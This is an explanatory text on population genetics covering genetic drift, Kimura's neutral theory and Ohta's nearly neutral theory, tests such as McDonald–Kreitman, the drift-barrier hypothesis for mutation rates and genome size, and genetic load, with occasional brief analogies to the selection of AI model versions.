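### Environments that reverse selection

Kimura modelled a changing environment by letting s vary at random between generations, with mean m and variance V. If the fluctuations are much stronger than drift, the outcome depends mainly on how m compares with V/2. When |m| is below V/2, either type can win, however large the population is. In Kimura's example, m is a tenth of V, so the variant is better on average. Starting from a 1% share, it still has only about a 3% chance of taking over.

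The same formula gives a variant that is worse on average by the same amount a 36% chance of taking over from an even split. If s has a standard deviation of 0.1, then V is 0.01 and m is −0.001. Under the 1/N rule, a constant handicap of that size would be decisive in a population of a million. Here the variant can win through a lucky run of environments, and a larger population does not average out that luck.

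*Asynchronous abundance fluctuations can drive giant genotype frequency fluctuations* finds a similar barrier for two genotypes whose numbers fluctuate out of step. When this noise, with strength δ, is much stronger than drift, selection cannot efficiently favor the fitter one if their fitness difference is below about (δ/2) · log(δNe). With δ = 0.01 and Ne of a million, this threshold is nearly 5%, compared with one in a million under the usual rule. *Seasonal fluctuations in fitness result in severe reductions in effective population size* reports that regular changes in fitness can also greatly strengthen drift.

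Averaging a variant's fitness over time can also be misleading. In a simulation by Song and Zhang with Ne = 1,000, a mutant had a 1% advantage until it reached 99% of the population and a 10% disadvantage after that. It became fixed even though its geometric mean fitness over the whole period was 0.9936, which would suggest that it was harmful. The disadvantage applied only above 99%, where drift had more influence than selection. Song and Zhang propose instead averaging the change in share that selection is expected to cause in each generation.

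### What the rule does not imply

Below the threshold, a harmful variant is still less likely to take over than a neutral one, because x / (e^x − 1) is less than 1 for every positive x. At x = 0.1, a harmful variant has 95% of the neutral chance, and an equally beneficial one has 105%. If both arise equally often, the harmful one accounts for 47.5% of takeovers. Harmful variants can account for most takeovers if they arise more often, as they usually do in nature. If they arise ten times as often, their share is 90%, even though selection still slightly favours the beneficial ones.

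The word "ineffective" describes the odds over many trials, not the result of any one. In a Moran population of ten, a single copy with a 1% handicap takes over 9.55% of the time, compared with 10% for a neutral variant. The expected gap would reach two standard errors only after about 18,000 trials. In any one trial, the variant will probably disappear simply because it starts as one copy among ten. A takeover also doesn't show that a variant was effectively neutral, since a strongly disadvantaged one occasionally succeeds.

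Tiny effects can also add up over many trials. Codons are the three-letter units of DNA that specify amino acids. Several codons can specify the same amino acid, and the fitness difference between them is very small. But a genome contains many codons, and Nei notes in *Selectionism and Neutralism in Molecular Evolution* that selection across all of them combined might explain why species use some codons more than others.

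Effectively neutral variants can still affect a population greatly, which is why Nei objects to Kimura's definition of neutrality. In a line of animals maintained by mating one brother with one sister, N is 2, so the definition counts even s = −0.25 as neutral. In Nei's example, an animal with two copies of such a mutation has half the normal fitness. If the mutation became fixed, the line would quickly lose in competition with the original line. Conversely, s = −0.001 in a population of a million is far from neutral on Kimura's definition, though animals with two copies are only 0.2% less fit.

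Nei would define neutrality by a mutation's effect once it is fixed, and treat its chance of fixation as secondary. Kimura's definition, which is based on that chance, is more useful for predicting which variants take over, because even a 0.1% handicap will almost certainly stop a variant from taking over a population of a million. But it is of little use for judging how much harm a takeover would do.

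Fitness also excludes any effect of a trait that does not change the number of offspring. A mutation that causes a painful disease in old age may have almost no effect on reproduction, so drift determines whether it spreads, even in fairly large populations. The same could be true of a trait that makes an AI model less safe, if the trait hardly affects which models developers build on.

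## The nearly neutral theory and its tests

If drift can fix slightly harmful variants in small populations, species with few breeding individuals should carry more of them in their DNA than species with many. The geneticist Tomoko Ohta drew this conclusion in 1973, when she amended the theory Kimura had published in 1968. Biologists have since tested her idea on many genomes, and they still disagree about how much of evolution it explains.

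### Kimura's neutral theory

Kimura's neutral theory is about differences in DNA and proteins, not visible traits. It holds that most new mutations either are too harmful to have much chance of fixing or affect fitness so little that drift can fix them, and that beneficial mutations are too rare to explain much of the difference between species. According to Galtier's *Half a Century of Controversy* (2024), the theory rested on the observations that populations contain a lot of genetic variation and that proteins change at a roughly constant rate. Kimura thought that selection could not explain either. According to *Molecular Population Genetics*, he reasoned that if selection had maintained or replaced so many variants, too many individuals would have failed to reproduce.

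Drift easily explains the constant rate. A substitution is a mutation that has fixed in a species. If neutral mutations arise at a rate μ per individual per generation, a haploid population of N individuals produces Nμ of them each generation. Each one fixes with probability 1/N, so the substitution rate is Nμ × 1/N = μ, and population size cancels out. If μ is one in a million, a population of 1,000 produces one neutral mutation every 1,000 generations, and one in 1,000 of these mutations fixes. A population of a million produces one every generation, and one in a million fixes. Both populations average one substitution per million generations.

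### Ohta's argument

In its original form, the theory sorted nearly all mutations into neutral and strongly harmful ones. Ohta's argument is about those in between, and it has four premises:

1. Harmful effects come in all sizes. Replacing one amino acid in a protein with a chemically similar one may reduce fitness by a hundredth of a percent, while another replacement may be fatal.
2. Harmful mutations outnumber beneficial ones, because a random change to a working protein is more likely to damage it than to improve it.
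3. Selection reliably removes a slightly harmful mutation only if its handicap is well above 1/Ne.
4. Species differ greatly in Ne.

A small population should therefore fix a larger fraction of its new mutations than a large one. In a haploid population with Ne = 1,000, a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.01% is 90% as likely to fix as a neutral one. With Ne = 100,000, that figure falls to almost zero.

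The conclusion depends on many mutations being slightly harmful. If every mutation were either strictly neutral or severely harmful, Ne would make no difference, because neutral mutations fix at the rate μ in populations of any size and severely harmful ones almost never fix. The conclusion also depends on harmful mutations being more common than beneficial ones, because Ne has the opposite effect on beneficial mutations. A large population produces more of them, and selection is better at fixing them. *Does effective population size affect rates of molecular evolution* points out that small and large populations could therefore both evolve quickly, for different reasons.

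Ohta's argument also addressed why proteins appeared to change at about the same rate per year in all species. Kimura's formula gives a constant rate per generation, so species with long generations should change more slowly per year, as DNA as a whole seemed to do. Ohta noted that species with long generations usually have small populations. They should therefore fix a larger share of their slightly harmful protein mutations, which would partly make up for having fewer generations per year.

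The flaw in the 1973 version was that fitness would fall forever, because nearly every mutation made its carrier slightly worse than the current type and some of these mutations fixed. In 1990 Ohta and Hidenori Tachida studied a model in which the fitness of each new mutant comes from the same distribution, however good or bad the current type is. Once a population has fixed several harmful mutations, a random new mutant is more likely to be an improvement, so the decline stops. Ohta's later theory therefore covers slightly beneficial mutations as well as slightly harmful ones.

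Suppose a single position in the DNA has two possible states, one 0.1% less fit than the other, and mutation is equally common in each direction. In a haploid population with Ne = 1,000, the worse state is fixed about 12% of the time, and with Ne = 100, about 45% of the time. In the long run, changes in the two directions are equally frequent, because each change to the worse state must reverse before it can happen again. A population of constant size can therefore keep fixing slightly harmful mutations without its fitness falling indefinitely.

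### From a spread of fitness effects to a substitution rate

The substitution rate of a mutation is the number of new copies per generation multiplied by each copy's chance of fixing. *From biophysics to evolutionary genetics* writes it as

u = N · μ · (1 − e^(−2ΔF)) / (1 − e^(−2NΔF)),

where ΔF is the fitness difference, and N is the effective population size. For a small handicap |s|, dividing u by μ gives x / (e^x − 1), with x = 2Ne|s|. This is the chance of fixation relative to a neutral variant from the section on the 1/N rule.

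The table compares two hypothetical sets of harmful mutations with the same average handicap of 0.1%. In the first set, every mutation has exactly that handicap. In the second, handicaps follow an exponential distribution, in which small effects are the most common. About 10% of the mutations in the second set have a handicap below 0.01%, and 5% have one above 0.3%.

| Ne | Rate if every handicap is 0.1% | Rate if handicaps vary around 0.1% |
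|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 31% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 0.000004% | 7.7% |
| 100,000 | effectively 0 | 0.8% |

*Substitution rates as a percentage of the neutral rate, for a haploid population.*

If every mutation has the same handicap, the substitution rate collapses between Ne = 1,000 and Ne = 10,000. If handicaps vary, the rate falls gradually, because some mutations are too mild for selection to remove even in a large population. At Ne = 10,000, the 18% of mutations with a handicap below 0.02% account for 95% of the substitutions.

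The right-hand column is the average of x / (e^x − 1) over the distribution. If X is 2Ne times the average handicap, this average is

(1/X) · [1/(1 + 1/X)² + 1/(2 + 1/X)² + 1/(3 + 1/X)² + …].

For large X it is close to 1.64/X, so a tenfold increase in Ne reduces the rate almost tenfold.

Other distributions give a weaker effect. If the handicaps follow a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of 0.2, many are very close to zero and a few are far above the average. A tenfold increase in Ne then reduces the rate by only about 37% once Ne is large. Ohta's theory therefore predicts the direction of the effect, but its size depends on the distribution of handicaps, which biologists have to estimate.

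### Protein-changing and silent substitutions

The usual test compares silent and protein-changing mutations in the same genes. Silent mutations leave the protein unchanged because several codons can specify the same amino acid. If silent mutations are roughly neutral, their substitution rate shows how fast mutations arise. The ratio of protein-changing to silent substitutions, with each count divided by the number of places where such a mutation could occur, then corresponds to the percentages in the table. A ratio of 0.1 means that protein-changing mutations fix at a tenth of the neutral rate.

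In 2005, the consortium that sequenced the chimpanzee genome found a ratio of roughly 0.2 between humans and chimpanzees, compared with 0.13 between mice and rats. Estimates of Ne are around 10,000 for humans and 100,000 for mice. The difference is in the direction Ohta predicted, and its size is close to what a gamma distribution with a shape parameter of about 0.2 would give. Two pairs of species are limited evidence, but Galtier reports extensive evidence from plants and animals that the ratio is higher in species whose Ne is probably small.

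Bacteria that live inside insect cells provide another test. Only a few pass from a mother to her offspring, so their Ne is low. *Reduced Selective Constraint in Endosymbionts* finds a genome-wide excess of substitutions that swap an amino acid for a chemically different one.

The pattern extends beyond proteins. Galtier notes that promoters, the stretches of DNA that help switch genes on, have stayed similar among rodents but decayed in primates, whose Ne is smaller. In bacteria and yeast, which have a very large Ne, highly expressed genes use the codons that work best. In large vertebrates, codon choice depends mostly on where a gene is in the genome.

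Some tests have found no effect of Ne, or have found that another process hides it. *Does effective population size affect rates of molecular evolution* compared the mitochondrial genes of parasitic bees with those of their much more numerous hosts and found no effect. *GC-biased gene conversion conceals the prediction of the nearly neutral theory* examined a process that hides the effect in birds. When an individual inherits G or C at a position from one parent and A or T from the other, it passes on the G or C slightly more than half the time. This bias makes G and C spread as if selection favored them, and like selection, it is more effective when Ne is large. It can therefore alter the ratio whether or not the mutations are harmful.

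A bigger weakness is that researchers rarely know the long-term Ne of a species, so they often infer it from body size or lifespan. But large, long-lived animals differ from small, short-lived ones in many other ways that could affect how their proteins evolve.

### The McDonald–Kreitman test

In 1991 John McDonald and Martin Kreitman published a test that does not require an estimate of Ne. It compares mutations that are still spreading or disappearing within a species with mutations that have fixed. If all these mutations are neutral, the ratio of protein-changing to silent mutations should be the same in both groups.

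McDonald and Kreitman counted the differences in one gene, *Adh*, in three species of fruit fly. They found two protein-changing variants and 42 silent ones within species, and seven protein-changing and 17 silent fixed differences between species. At the ratio seen within species, the 17 silent substitutions should have come with about 0.8 protein-changing ones, not seven. A difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. By this calculation, positive selection fixed about 6.2 of the seven, or 88%.

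Kern and Hahn, in *The Neutral Theory in Light of Natural Selection*, report that studies of many fruit-fly genes have attributed about 50% of protein substitutions to positive selection. The overall estimate for humans is zero, although many proteins that interact with pathogens have adapted. Galtier reports that estimates across microbes, plants and animals range from nearly zero to roughly 90%, partly because researchers used different genes and methods.

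Slightly harmful mutations can bias these estimates in either direction. They often persist for a while as rare variants but seldom fix, which inflates the count of protein-changing variants within species and hides some adaptation. The bias can reverse if a species' population used to be small, because it may have fixed many slightly harmful mutations that selection would now remove. The resulting excess of protein-changing substitutions is then mistaken for positive selection.

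In *Two decades of suspect evidence for adaptive molecular evolution* (2021), Chen, Yang and colleagues argue that this kind of mistake is widespread. When they applied the McDonald–Kreitman test and another standard method to the same fruit-fly and *Arabidopsis* genomes, the two methods flagged largely different genes. They conclude that both methods produce false signs of positive selection when selection becomes more or less strict in removing harmful mutations.

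### The selectionist reply

Selectionists give natural selection the main role in molecular evolution. One of them, John Gillespie, argued that proteins evolve less steadily than the neutral theory requires. If substitutions occurred at random at a constant rate, the number per lineage would follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The actual variance is larger. Gillespie also showed that several models driven by selection produce only modest departures from a constant rate, so a roughly constant rate is not strong evidence for drift.

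In 2018, fifty years after Kimura's paper, Kern and Hahn argued that the field should reject the neutral theory. By their definition, the theory claims that differences between species come from neutral substitutions, and that variation within species is neutral and reflects a balance between mutation and drift. They also argue that Kimura's original calculation overestimated how fast selection would have to work, because he put the number of protein-coding positions in a mammal's genome at four billion, when even the largest genomes have about 30 million.

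Their broadest evidence comes from recombination, the shuffling of DNA between the two copies of a chromosome. When a beneficial mutation spreads, it carries nearby DNA with it and displaces other versions of that DNA. When selection removes a harmful mutation, it removes nearby variants too. Recombination limits both effects by separating neighboring variants, so regions with little recombination should have less variation. Kern and Hahn cite data from 40 plant and animal genomes, where variation is usually higher in regions with more recombination. They conclude that selection on nearby mutations affects almost every part of every genome, so variation is not at the balance that the neutral theory assumes.

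This could also help to explain Lewontin's paradox, a long-standing problem for the neutral theory. Under the theory, variation within a species should be proportional to Ne multiplied by the mutation rate, but very numerous species have far less variation than expected from their headcounts. Past population crashes could also explain the paradox, and Galtier notes that the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

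In *The importance of the Neutral Theory in 1968 and 50 years on*, Jensen, Payseur and colleagues (2019) reply that Kern and Hahn's definition is too narrow, because Kimura and Ohta never claimed that all changes were neutral. They add that the 50% estimate for fruit flies mostly concerns DNA that codes for proteins, which is less than 2% of the human genome. They also think the removal of harmful mutations explains most of the link with recombination. A model of this process fit human data much better than a model of recurring beneficial mutations. Recombination may also cause some mutations, which would contribute to this link.

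Selection on nearby mutations leaves a neutral mutation's chance of fixing at 1/N, but to a first approximation it lowers the region's Ne, so more mutations there are effectively neutral. Jensen and colleagues therefore see such selection as support for Ohta's argument, and *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* makes the same point.

Much of the dispute is about what the neutral theory includes. If it includes the claim that nearly all differences between species' proteins are neutral, the McDonald–Kreitman results are strong evidence against it in fruit flies, even allowing for biases in the test. Galtier concludes that research on protein evolution has rejected this claim and has also shown that drift is important. Ohta's claim that slightly harmful mutations fix more often when Ne is low is compatible with both sides of the dispute, because beneficial substitutions can occur alongside harmful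 ones.

### Beneficial mutations that do not fix

Laboratory evidence has since raised a new problem, which is that beneficial mutations may be more common than the theory assumes. Researchers can now make thousands of versions of a gene and measure how each one affects growth. *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution* (Zhang, Song and others, 2025) uses such measurements to estimate that about 1% of protein-changing mutations are beneficial. *Scaling the fitness effects of mutations with respect to differentially adapted Arabidopsis* also reports that, in plants growing under natural conditions, beneficial mutations are much more common than earlier work predicted.

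Suppose that 1% of protein-changing mutations are beneficial, each with an advantage of 1%, in a haploid population with Ne of a million. Each beneficial mutation then fixes about 2% of the time, which is 20,000 times as often as a neutral mutation. These mutations alone would give a ratio of protein-changing to silent substitutions of about 200, but the ratio in real genomes is usually well below 1.

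Zhang and co-authors argue that environments change too quickly for helpful mutations to fix. A mutation that helps in one environment often harms in another, so it starts to spread but disappears when the environment changes. Neutral mutations continue to fix at their usual rate, so the long-term record looks neutral. In a University of Michigan news release, Zhang said that "the outcome was neutral, but the process was not neutral." Chen and Zhang had proposed this idea in 2020.

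To test the idea, the team let yeast evolve for 800 generations in constant and in changing environments. Fewer beneficial mutations became fixed when the environment kept changing. One of the paper's reviewers put the ratio of protein-changing to silent mutations at about 1.5 to 2 in constant environments and 0.8 to 1.8 in changing ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but both ranges are far above the ratios found between species in nature.

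Reviewers also questioned the 1% estimate. Omitting essential genes could inflate it, because many mutations in those genes would be lethal. Many of the measured benefits were so small that a stricter cutoff might reclassify them as neutral, and the growth conditions were artificial. Another reviewer said that the manuscript treated the neutral theory as something of a straw man, since most researchers already accept that both drift and selection play a role. A more favorable commentary from December 2025, *Deep mutational scans clarify the record of evolution*, credits the work with reconciling the many beneficial mutations seen in laboratories with a long-term record that resembles neutrality.

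Changing environments may not always hold back beneficial mutations. *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* models populations in which several mutations compete at once. A mutation that is very good in one environment and bad in another can beat one that is better on average, because its lineage grows quickly in good conditions and picks up further beneficial mutations before the environment changes. This effect is strongest when the environment changes slowly or irregularly.

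If the adaptive-tracking model is right, a great deal of short-term selection could occur and still leave a record that looks neutral. The model would still be compatible with Ohta's theory. In the team's simulations, reducing Ne increased the share of fixed mutations that were harmful.

### The drift barrier and mutation rates

The geneticist Michael Lynch applied the same reasoning to the mutation rate. Harmful mutations outnumber beneficial ones, so an organism should usually benefit from copying its DNA more accurately. In 1937 Alfred Sturtevant asked why selection had not reduced the mutation rate to zero. Lynch's answer is the drift barrier described earlier. Once the rate is low enough, any further reduction is effectively neutral.

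A variant that raises the mutation rate is harmful mainly because of the extra mutations it causes. In sexual species, recombination soon separates the variant from most of these mutations. According to Beichman, Zhu and Harris (2024), in *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates*, Lynch estimated that the variant's disadvantage is therefore about equal to the harm done by one generation's extra mutations.

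Suppose each individual has one new harmful mutation on average, and each mutation reduces fitness by 1%. A variant that raises the mutation rate by 1% then adds 0.01 mutations per generation, which lowers fitness by 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. Selection can remove it if Ne is well above 10,000. If the starting rate were 0.1 mutations per generation, the same proportional increase would lower fitness by 0.001%, and selection could remove the variant only if Ne were well above 100,000. Mutation rates should therefore settle at lower levels in larger populations.

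Comparisons across species are consistent with this. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026) reports that mutation rates per base pair per generation are two to three orders of magnitude lower in single-celled eukaryotes than in vertebrates, whose Ne is much smaller. The rate is about 1.2 × 10^−8 in humans and 3.5 to 5.4 × 10^−9 in mice. Beichman and colleagues also cite a study of 68 vertebrate species by Bergeron and others, in which species with a larger Ne had significantly lower rates.

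Whales are a useful test because some live for 200 years, and avoiding cancer for that long might have required very accurate DNA repair. A study of several baleen whale species found an average mutation rate of 1.11 × 10^−8, close to the human rate and high for a mammal. This fits the drift barrier, since whales have a limited Ne. But Bergeron's study also linked high mutation rates to long generations and few offspring, which usually go with a small Ne. A longer generation gives mutations more time to occur, even if selection against mutation is equally effective.

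The bread mold *Neurospora crassa* is a clear exception to the trend. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Repeat-induced point mutation in Neurospora crassa causes the highest known mutation rate*, sequenced parents and their spores and found 3.38 × 10^−6 mutations per base pair per sexual generation. This is about 100 times the highest rate known in any other cellular organism, and well above what its Ne would suggest. The mold mutates duplicated DNA before its spores form, a defence that disables transposable elements (stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome) and accounts for 93–98% of the mutations.

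Each spore also gets about five new mutations in its protein-coding DNA, about ten times the previous record. Wang and colleagues suggest that the benefit of controlling transposable elements might outweigh the harm from these mutations. If so, selection would have favored a higher mutation rate, contrary to the drift-barrier hypothesis. But the mold's mutation rate during asexual growth is similar to that of other fungi, so its ordinary DNA copying may still fit the hypothesis.

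### Yeast far above the barrier

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from baker's yeast. In *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, Liu and Zhang (2021) reasoned that if selection had already pushed the mutation rate as low as it could, random mutations should almost always raise it. They started 96 lines from one strain and disabled a DNA repair gene so that mutations would accumulate quickly. The lines grew for about 1,500 generations on average, passing through a single cell 80 times. This kept Ne at about 10, so selection had little influence on most mutations.

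The surviving lines gained an average of 879 mutations each and grew 41% more slowly. Liu and Zhang then restored the repair gene and measured the mutation rates of 44 lines. The rate was significantly higher than the original strain's in 19 lines and significantly lower in 13, including ten where it had fallen by at least half. Deleting a single gene, *PSP2*, also nearly halved the rate. Large reductions are therefore easy to produce in yeast, which would be surprising if its mutation rate were already near the minimum.

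Liu and Zhang also compared seven natural yeast strains. The strains' mutation rates varied at least 540 times less than they would if drift alone controlled them, and selection seemed to oppose both increases and decreases in the rate. Finally, they estimated the drift barrier for nine species. The table shows six of them, with rates in mutations per generation across the functional part of the genome.

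| Species | Ne | Estimated barrier | Actual rate | Actual rate ÷ barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 400 million | 0.0000004 | 0.00083 | 2,100 |
| Baker's yeast | 10 million | 0.0000005 | 0.0017 | 3,400 |
| Fruit fly | 1 million | 0.0015 | 0.19 | 130 |
| *Arabidopsis* | 400,000 | 0.0038 | 0.29 | 76 |
| Mouse | 100,000 | 0.015 | 0.70 | 47 |
| Human | 10,000 | 0.15 | 2.9 | 19 |

The mutation rates of all six species are far above the barrier. But they rise steadily as Ne falls, as the drift-barrier hypothesis predicts, although part of the rise is because species with a small Ne often have more functional DNA. The human rate is also much closer to the barrier than the yeast rate. Drift may therefore matter more in species with a small Ne, even if another force keeps the rates of microbes well above their minimum. The estimated barriers depend on assumptions about how harmful mutations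 are, although a several-thousandfold gap leaves a lot of room for error.

It is unclear what that other force is. There are two possible explanations: copying DNA more accurately takes time and energy, and a population with too few mutations may adapt too slowly. Beichman and colleagues find limited support for either. Direct evidence shows a trade-off between accuracy and speed in RNA viruses, but outside viruses the energy needed for accurate copying seems to explain little of the variation in mutation rates.

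### Genome size

Lynch and John Conery extended the argument to genome size in 2003. A stretch of useless DNA does little harm, so selection may not remove it from a small population. Species with a small Ne should therefore have larger genomes. This could explain why animals and plants have so much more DNA than bacteria.

Roddy, Alvarez-Ponce and Roy (2021), in *Mammals with Small Populations Do Not Exhibit Larger Genomes*, tested the prediction in 199 mammal species. The correlation between population size and genome size was essentially zero (0.0006). The relation within genera was positive in 18 genera and negative, as predicted, in only ten. Some analyses found the predicted relation, but it was no longer significant once Roddy and colleagues accounted for the similarity between closely related species.

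The study used headcounts estimated from population density and geographic range instead of Ne. Roddy and colleagues argue that headcounts differ among mammals by much more than the errors this substitution is likely to introduce. They accept that Ne may still have a minor effect. Mammals cover only a small part of the range of population sizes between bacteria and elephants, so the result does not rule out an effect across all of life.

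Evidence from other groups is mixed. Galtier reports that genome size followed Ne in some animal comparisons but not in others, that the results for plants were equally unclear, and that Ne predicts genome size poorly in bacteria and other prokaryotes. One possible reason is that very small insertions and deletions may be effectively neutral in almost any species, while large changes, such as whole-genome duplication, may affect fitness enough for selection to act on them even in small populations. The fate of either kind of change would then depend little on Ne.

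### The state of the evidence in 2026

De Manuel and colleagues concluded in a 2026 review that the drift barrier fits comparisons between single-celled organisms and vertebrates, but that it is "less clear" whether it explains differences among vertebrates or among mammals. Ne varies much less within these groups. In the estimates they collected from family sequencing, nearly all animals have between about 10^−9 and 10^−8 mutations per base pair per generation, although their generation times vary by a factor of 1,000. They argue that drift alone would not produce such similar rates and that strong selection must be involved.

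Zhu and others extended the drift-barrier model in a way that may explain part of this similarity. Suppose a variant adds mutations every year rather than every generation. In a species with a 20-year generation time, it adds 20 times as many mutations before reproduction as in a species with a one-year generation time, so its handicap is 20 times larger. If the long-lived species also has an Ne 20 times smaller, the product of Ne and the handicap is the same for both. Selection then removes the variant equally well in each, and the two species should have similar mutation rates per generation.

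De Manuel and colleagues leave open whether selection has pushed animal mutation rates as low as drift allows or holds them at an optimum where greater accuracy would reduce fitness overall.

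## Genetic load: how much harm drift can accumulate

Harmful variants can persist in a population in a minority of its members, or drift can fix them. Either way, the average individual reproduces less well than the best type would. Geneticists call this shortfall the genetic load. If the best type has fitness W_best and the population's average fitness is W, the load is

L = (W_best − W) / W_best.

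A load of 0.06 means the average individual leaves 6% fewer offspring than the best type would. The term comes from Hermann Muller's 1950 article *Our load of mutations*, about the deaths needed to keep removing harmful mutations from a population.

Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, sorted loads by their cause. Mutational load comes from harmful variants that mutation keeps supplying and selection has not yet removed. Segregational load arises when individuals with two different copies of a gene are the fittest, because some of their offspring inherit two identical copies. Lag load arises when a population has not yet adapted to a changed environment. Drift load comes from harmful variants that drift has fixed, and it matters only in fairly small populations. Mutational load exists in populations of every size, and it is easy to calculate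 for large ones.

### Haldane's result for large populations

In 1937 J. B. S. Haldane showed that the mutational load of a very large population depends on how often harmful mutations occur and hardly at all on how harmful they are. Suppose that a haploid population is so large that drift has no effect. The best type has fitness 1, and a harmful variant has fitness 1 − |s|. Each offspring of the best type mutates into the harmful variant with probability u, and mutation in the other direction is rare enough to ignore. If p is the best type's share of the population, its share in the next generation is

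p′ = p · (1 − u) / W.

The best type becomes more common because its fitness is above the average W, but it loses a fraction u of its offspring to mutation. Its frequency stays constant (p′ = p) when W = 1 − u. The load is therefore u and does not depend on |s|.

The handicap does affect how common the variant is. Average fitness is also 1 − q|s|, where q is the variant's share, so q = u/|s|. If one birth in 1,000 produces the variant, a variant with a 50% handicap makes up 0.2% of the population, and one with a 1% handicap makes up 10%. The load is 0.1% in both cases because selection removes the milder variant more slowly, so its smaller handicap affects proportionally more carriers.

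The result holds only when |s| is much larger than u. In diploids, the load from each gene is between u and 2u, depending on how much harm a single copy does. If individuals have an average of U new harmful mutations across the genome, and the effects of these mutations multiply, average fitness is about e^(−U). The load is then about 10% for U = 0.1 and 63% for U = 1.

A load of 63% is less catastrophic than it sounds, because it is measured against an individual with no harmful mutations. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (2020) argues that this comparison makes sense for many microbes but not for humans. *E. coli* has about 0.0001 harmful mutations per genome per generation. If each one lowers fitness by 0.1%, about 90% of the bacteria carry none, so the best type is also the most common. No human without harmful mutations has ever existed. *Fixation of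 New Mutations in Small Populations* (Whitlock and Bürger, 2004) also calls the idea of a best type an idealisation that needs caution.

### How long a small population spends with the worse type

Haldane's calculation assumes that the best type never disappears. In a small population it can, and the load then depends on how long the population stays without it. *The Mutation Load in Small Populations* (Kimura, Maruyama and Crow, 1963) analyzed this problem using diffusion theory. *Risk of Population Extinction from Fixation of Deleterious and Reverse Mutations* (Lande, 1998) later found that a simpler model, in which harmful and normal variants alternately become fixed, gives nearly the same load for almost all parameter values.

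The simpler model works when mutation is so rare that the population almost always consists of a single type. In a Moran population of five where one birth in 1,000 produces a mutant of the other type, a mutant appears about once every 200 generations. While the better type makes up the population, each worse mutant, with r = 0.9, takes over with probability 0.160, so the better type lasts about 1,250 generations on average. While the worse type makes up the population, each better mutant takes over with probability 0.244, so the worse type lasts about 820 generations. The worse type therefore makes up the population 820/(1,250 + 820), or 40%, of the time.

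The general formula follows from the ratio between the two chances of fixation, which is r^(N−1). If mutation turns the better type into the worse one k times as often as the reverse, the odds of finding the population fixed for the worse type are

k · r^(N−1) to 1.

With N = 5, k = 1 and r = 0.9, the odds are 0.66 to 1. The mutation rate does not affect these odds, because if mutations were ten times rarer, both types would last ten times as long and their shares of time would stay the same. The same odds apply to two rival versions of an AI model if a handful of lineages replace one another in this way.

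The long-run load is the worse type's share of the time multiplied by its handicap.

| Handicap | Time with worse type, N = 5 | Load, N = 5 | Time with worse type, N = 20 | Load, N = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 0.005 | 45% | 0.005 |
| 5% | 45% | 0.022 | 27% | 0.014 |
| 10% | 40% | 0.040 | 12% | 0.012 |
| 25% | 24% | 0.060 | 0.4% | 0.001 |
| 50% | 6% | 0.029 | 0.0002% | 0.000001 |

*Long-run results in a Moran population with equal mutation in both directions (k = 1).*

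In a population of five, the load peaks at about 0.06, when the inferior variant has a handicap of about 25%. In a population of 20, it peaks at 0.014, at a handicap of about 6%. Except in the very smallest populations, the peak load is about 0.28/N and occurs at a handicap of about 1.3/N, where N is the population size. By comparison, Haldane's load from a single gene is 0.00001 if mutations occur once in 100,000 births.

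Mutation bias toward the worse type makes the load much larger. If the worse type arises ten times as often as the better one, a population of five spends 87% of its time with the worse type when the handicap is 10%. With the same bias, the peak load rises to 0.23, at a handicap of about 38%. If the better type can never arise again, the load eventually equals the whole handicap.

Mutation can be biased toward inferior types simply because there are more of them. Suppose there is one best type and 20 others, each 10% less fit, and that mutation turns any type into any other equally often. A population of five then spends about 0.66 times as long with each inferior type as with the best one, so it spends about 13 times as long with the 20 combined, or 93% of its time. A population of 100 spends only 0.06% of its time with an inferior type.

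Sella and Hirsh (2005) show in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* that models of this kind match the mathematics of thermodynamics. A cold physical system settles into its lowest-energy state, while a hot one spends much of its time in the far more numerous higher-energy states. A small population corresponds to a high temperature.

The formula also assumes that every individual can replace every other. *Graph-structured populations elucidate the role of deleterious mutations in long-term evolution* (Sharma, Das and colleagues, 2025) studies populations on networks, including a star, in which one central individual is connected to all the others and they are connected only to it. In one version of the model, a random individual dies and a neighbour reproduces to fill the gap. If the offspring is a mutant, it stays at its parent's position and the non-mutant copy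 moves into the gap. Most deaths are at the edge of the star, so most mutants appear at its centre, from which they can spread easily. In a very large population, such a mutant takes over with probability r/(1 + r), which is 47% for r = 0.9.

A better mutant takes over a worse population with probability 1/(1 + r), so with equal mutation in both directions, the long-run odds of the population having the worse type are r to 1. Even an enormous star-shaped population would therefore spend 47% of its time with a type that has a 10% handicap. Sharma and colleagues found more generally that networks tend to reach lower fitness in the long run if they make it easier for every kind of mutant to take over, including beneficial ones, and higher fitness if they make takeovers harder.

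### Why moderately harmful variants do the most damage

The load peaks at an intermediate handicap because it is the product of the handicap and the chance that the variant is fixed, which falls as the handicap grows. In a population of five, a variant with a 1% handicap does almost no harm even though it is fixed almost half the time, and a variant with a 50% handicap is fixed only 6% of the time.

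A single new mutation whose damage never reverses also does the most expected damage at an intermediate handicap. Its expected damage is its chance of fixation multiplied by its handicap. In a Moran population of five, this is 0.016 for a handicap of either 10% or 50%, and it peaks at 0.026 near 28%. In larger populations, the most damaging handicap is about 1.6/N. Whitlock and Bürger put the most damaging value of s at about 0.4/Ne for diploids. Their s is the handicap from one copy, and a fixed mutation is present in two copies, so its total handicap is about 0.8/Ne.

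Mutations this mild can matter because a genome has room for many of them. Ohta and Kimura (1971), in *Genetic Load Due to Mutations with Very Small Effects*, pointed out that mutations with s around 1/Ne can create a considerable load. Suppose a haploid population with Ne = 1,000 has 10,000 independent sites, each with a harmful variant whose handicap is 0.064%, the size that creates the most load at this Ne. With equal mutation in both directions, the harmful variant is fixed at about 22% of the sites at any time. Each site contributes only 0.014% to the load on average, but the combined load is 75%. With Ne = 10,000 and the same handicaps, selection would keep nearly all the sites in their better state.

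In reality handicaps vary, so some mutations are near the worst value whatever the size of the population. If handicaps follow an exponential distribution and most are well above the 1/Ne threshold, average fitness falls each generation by a fraction of about

U / (8 · Ne² · λ),

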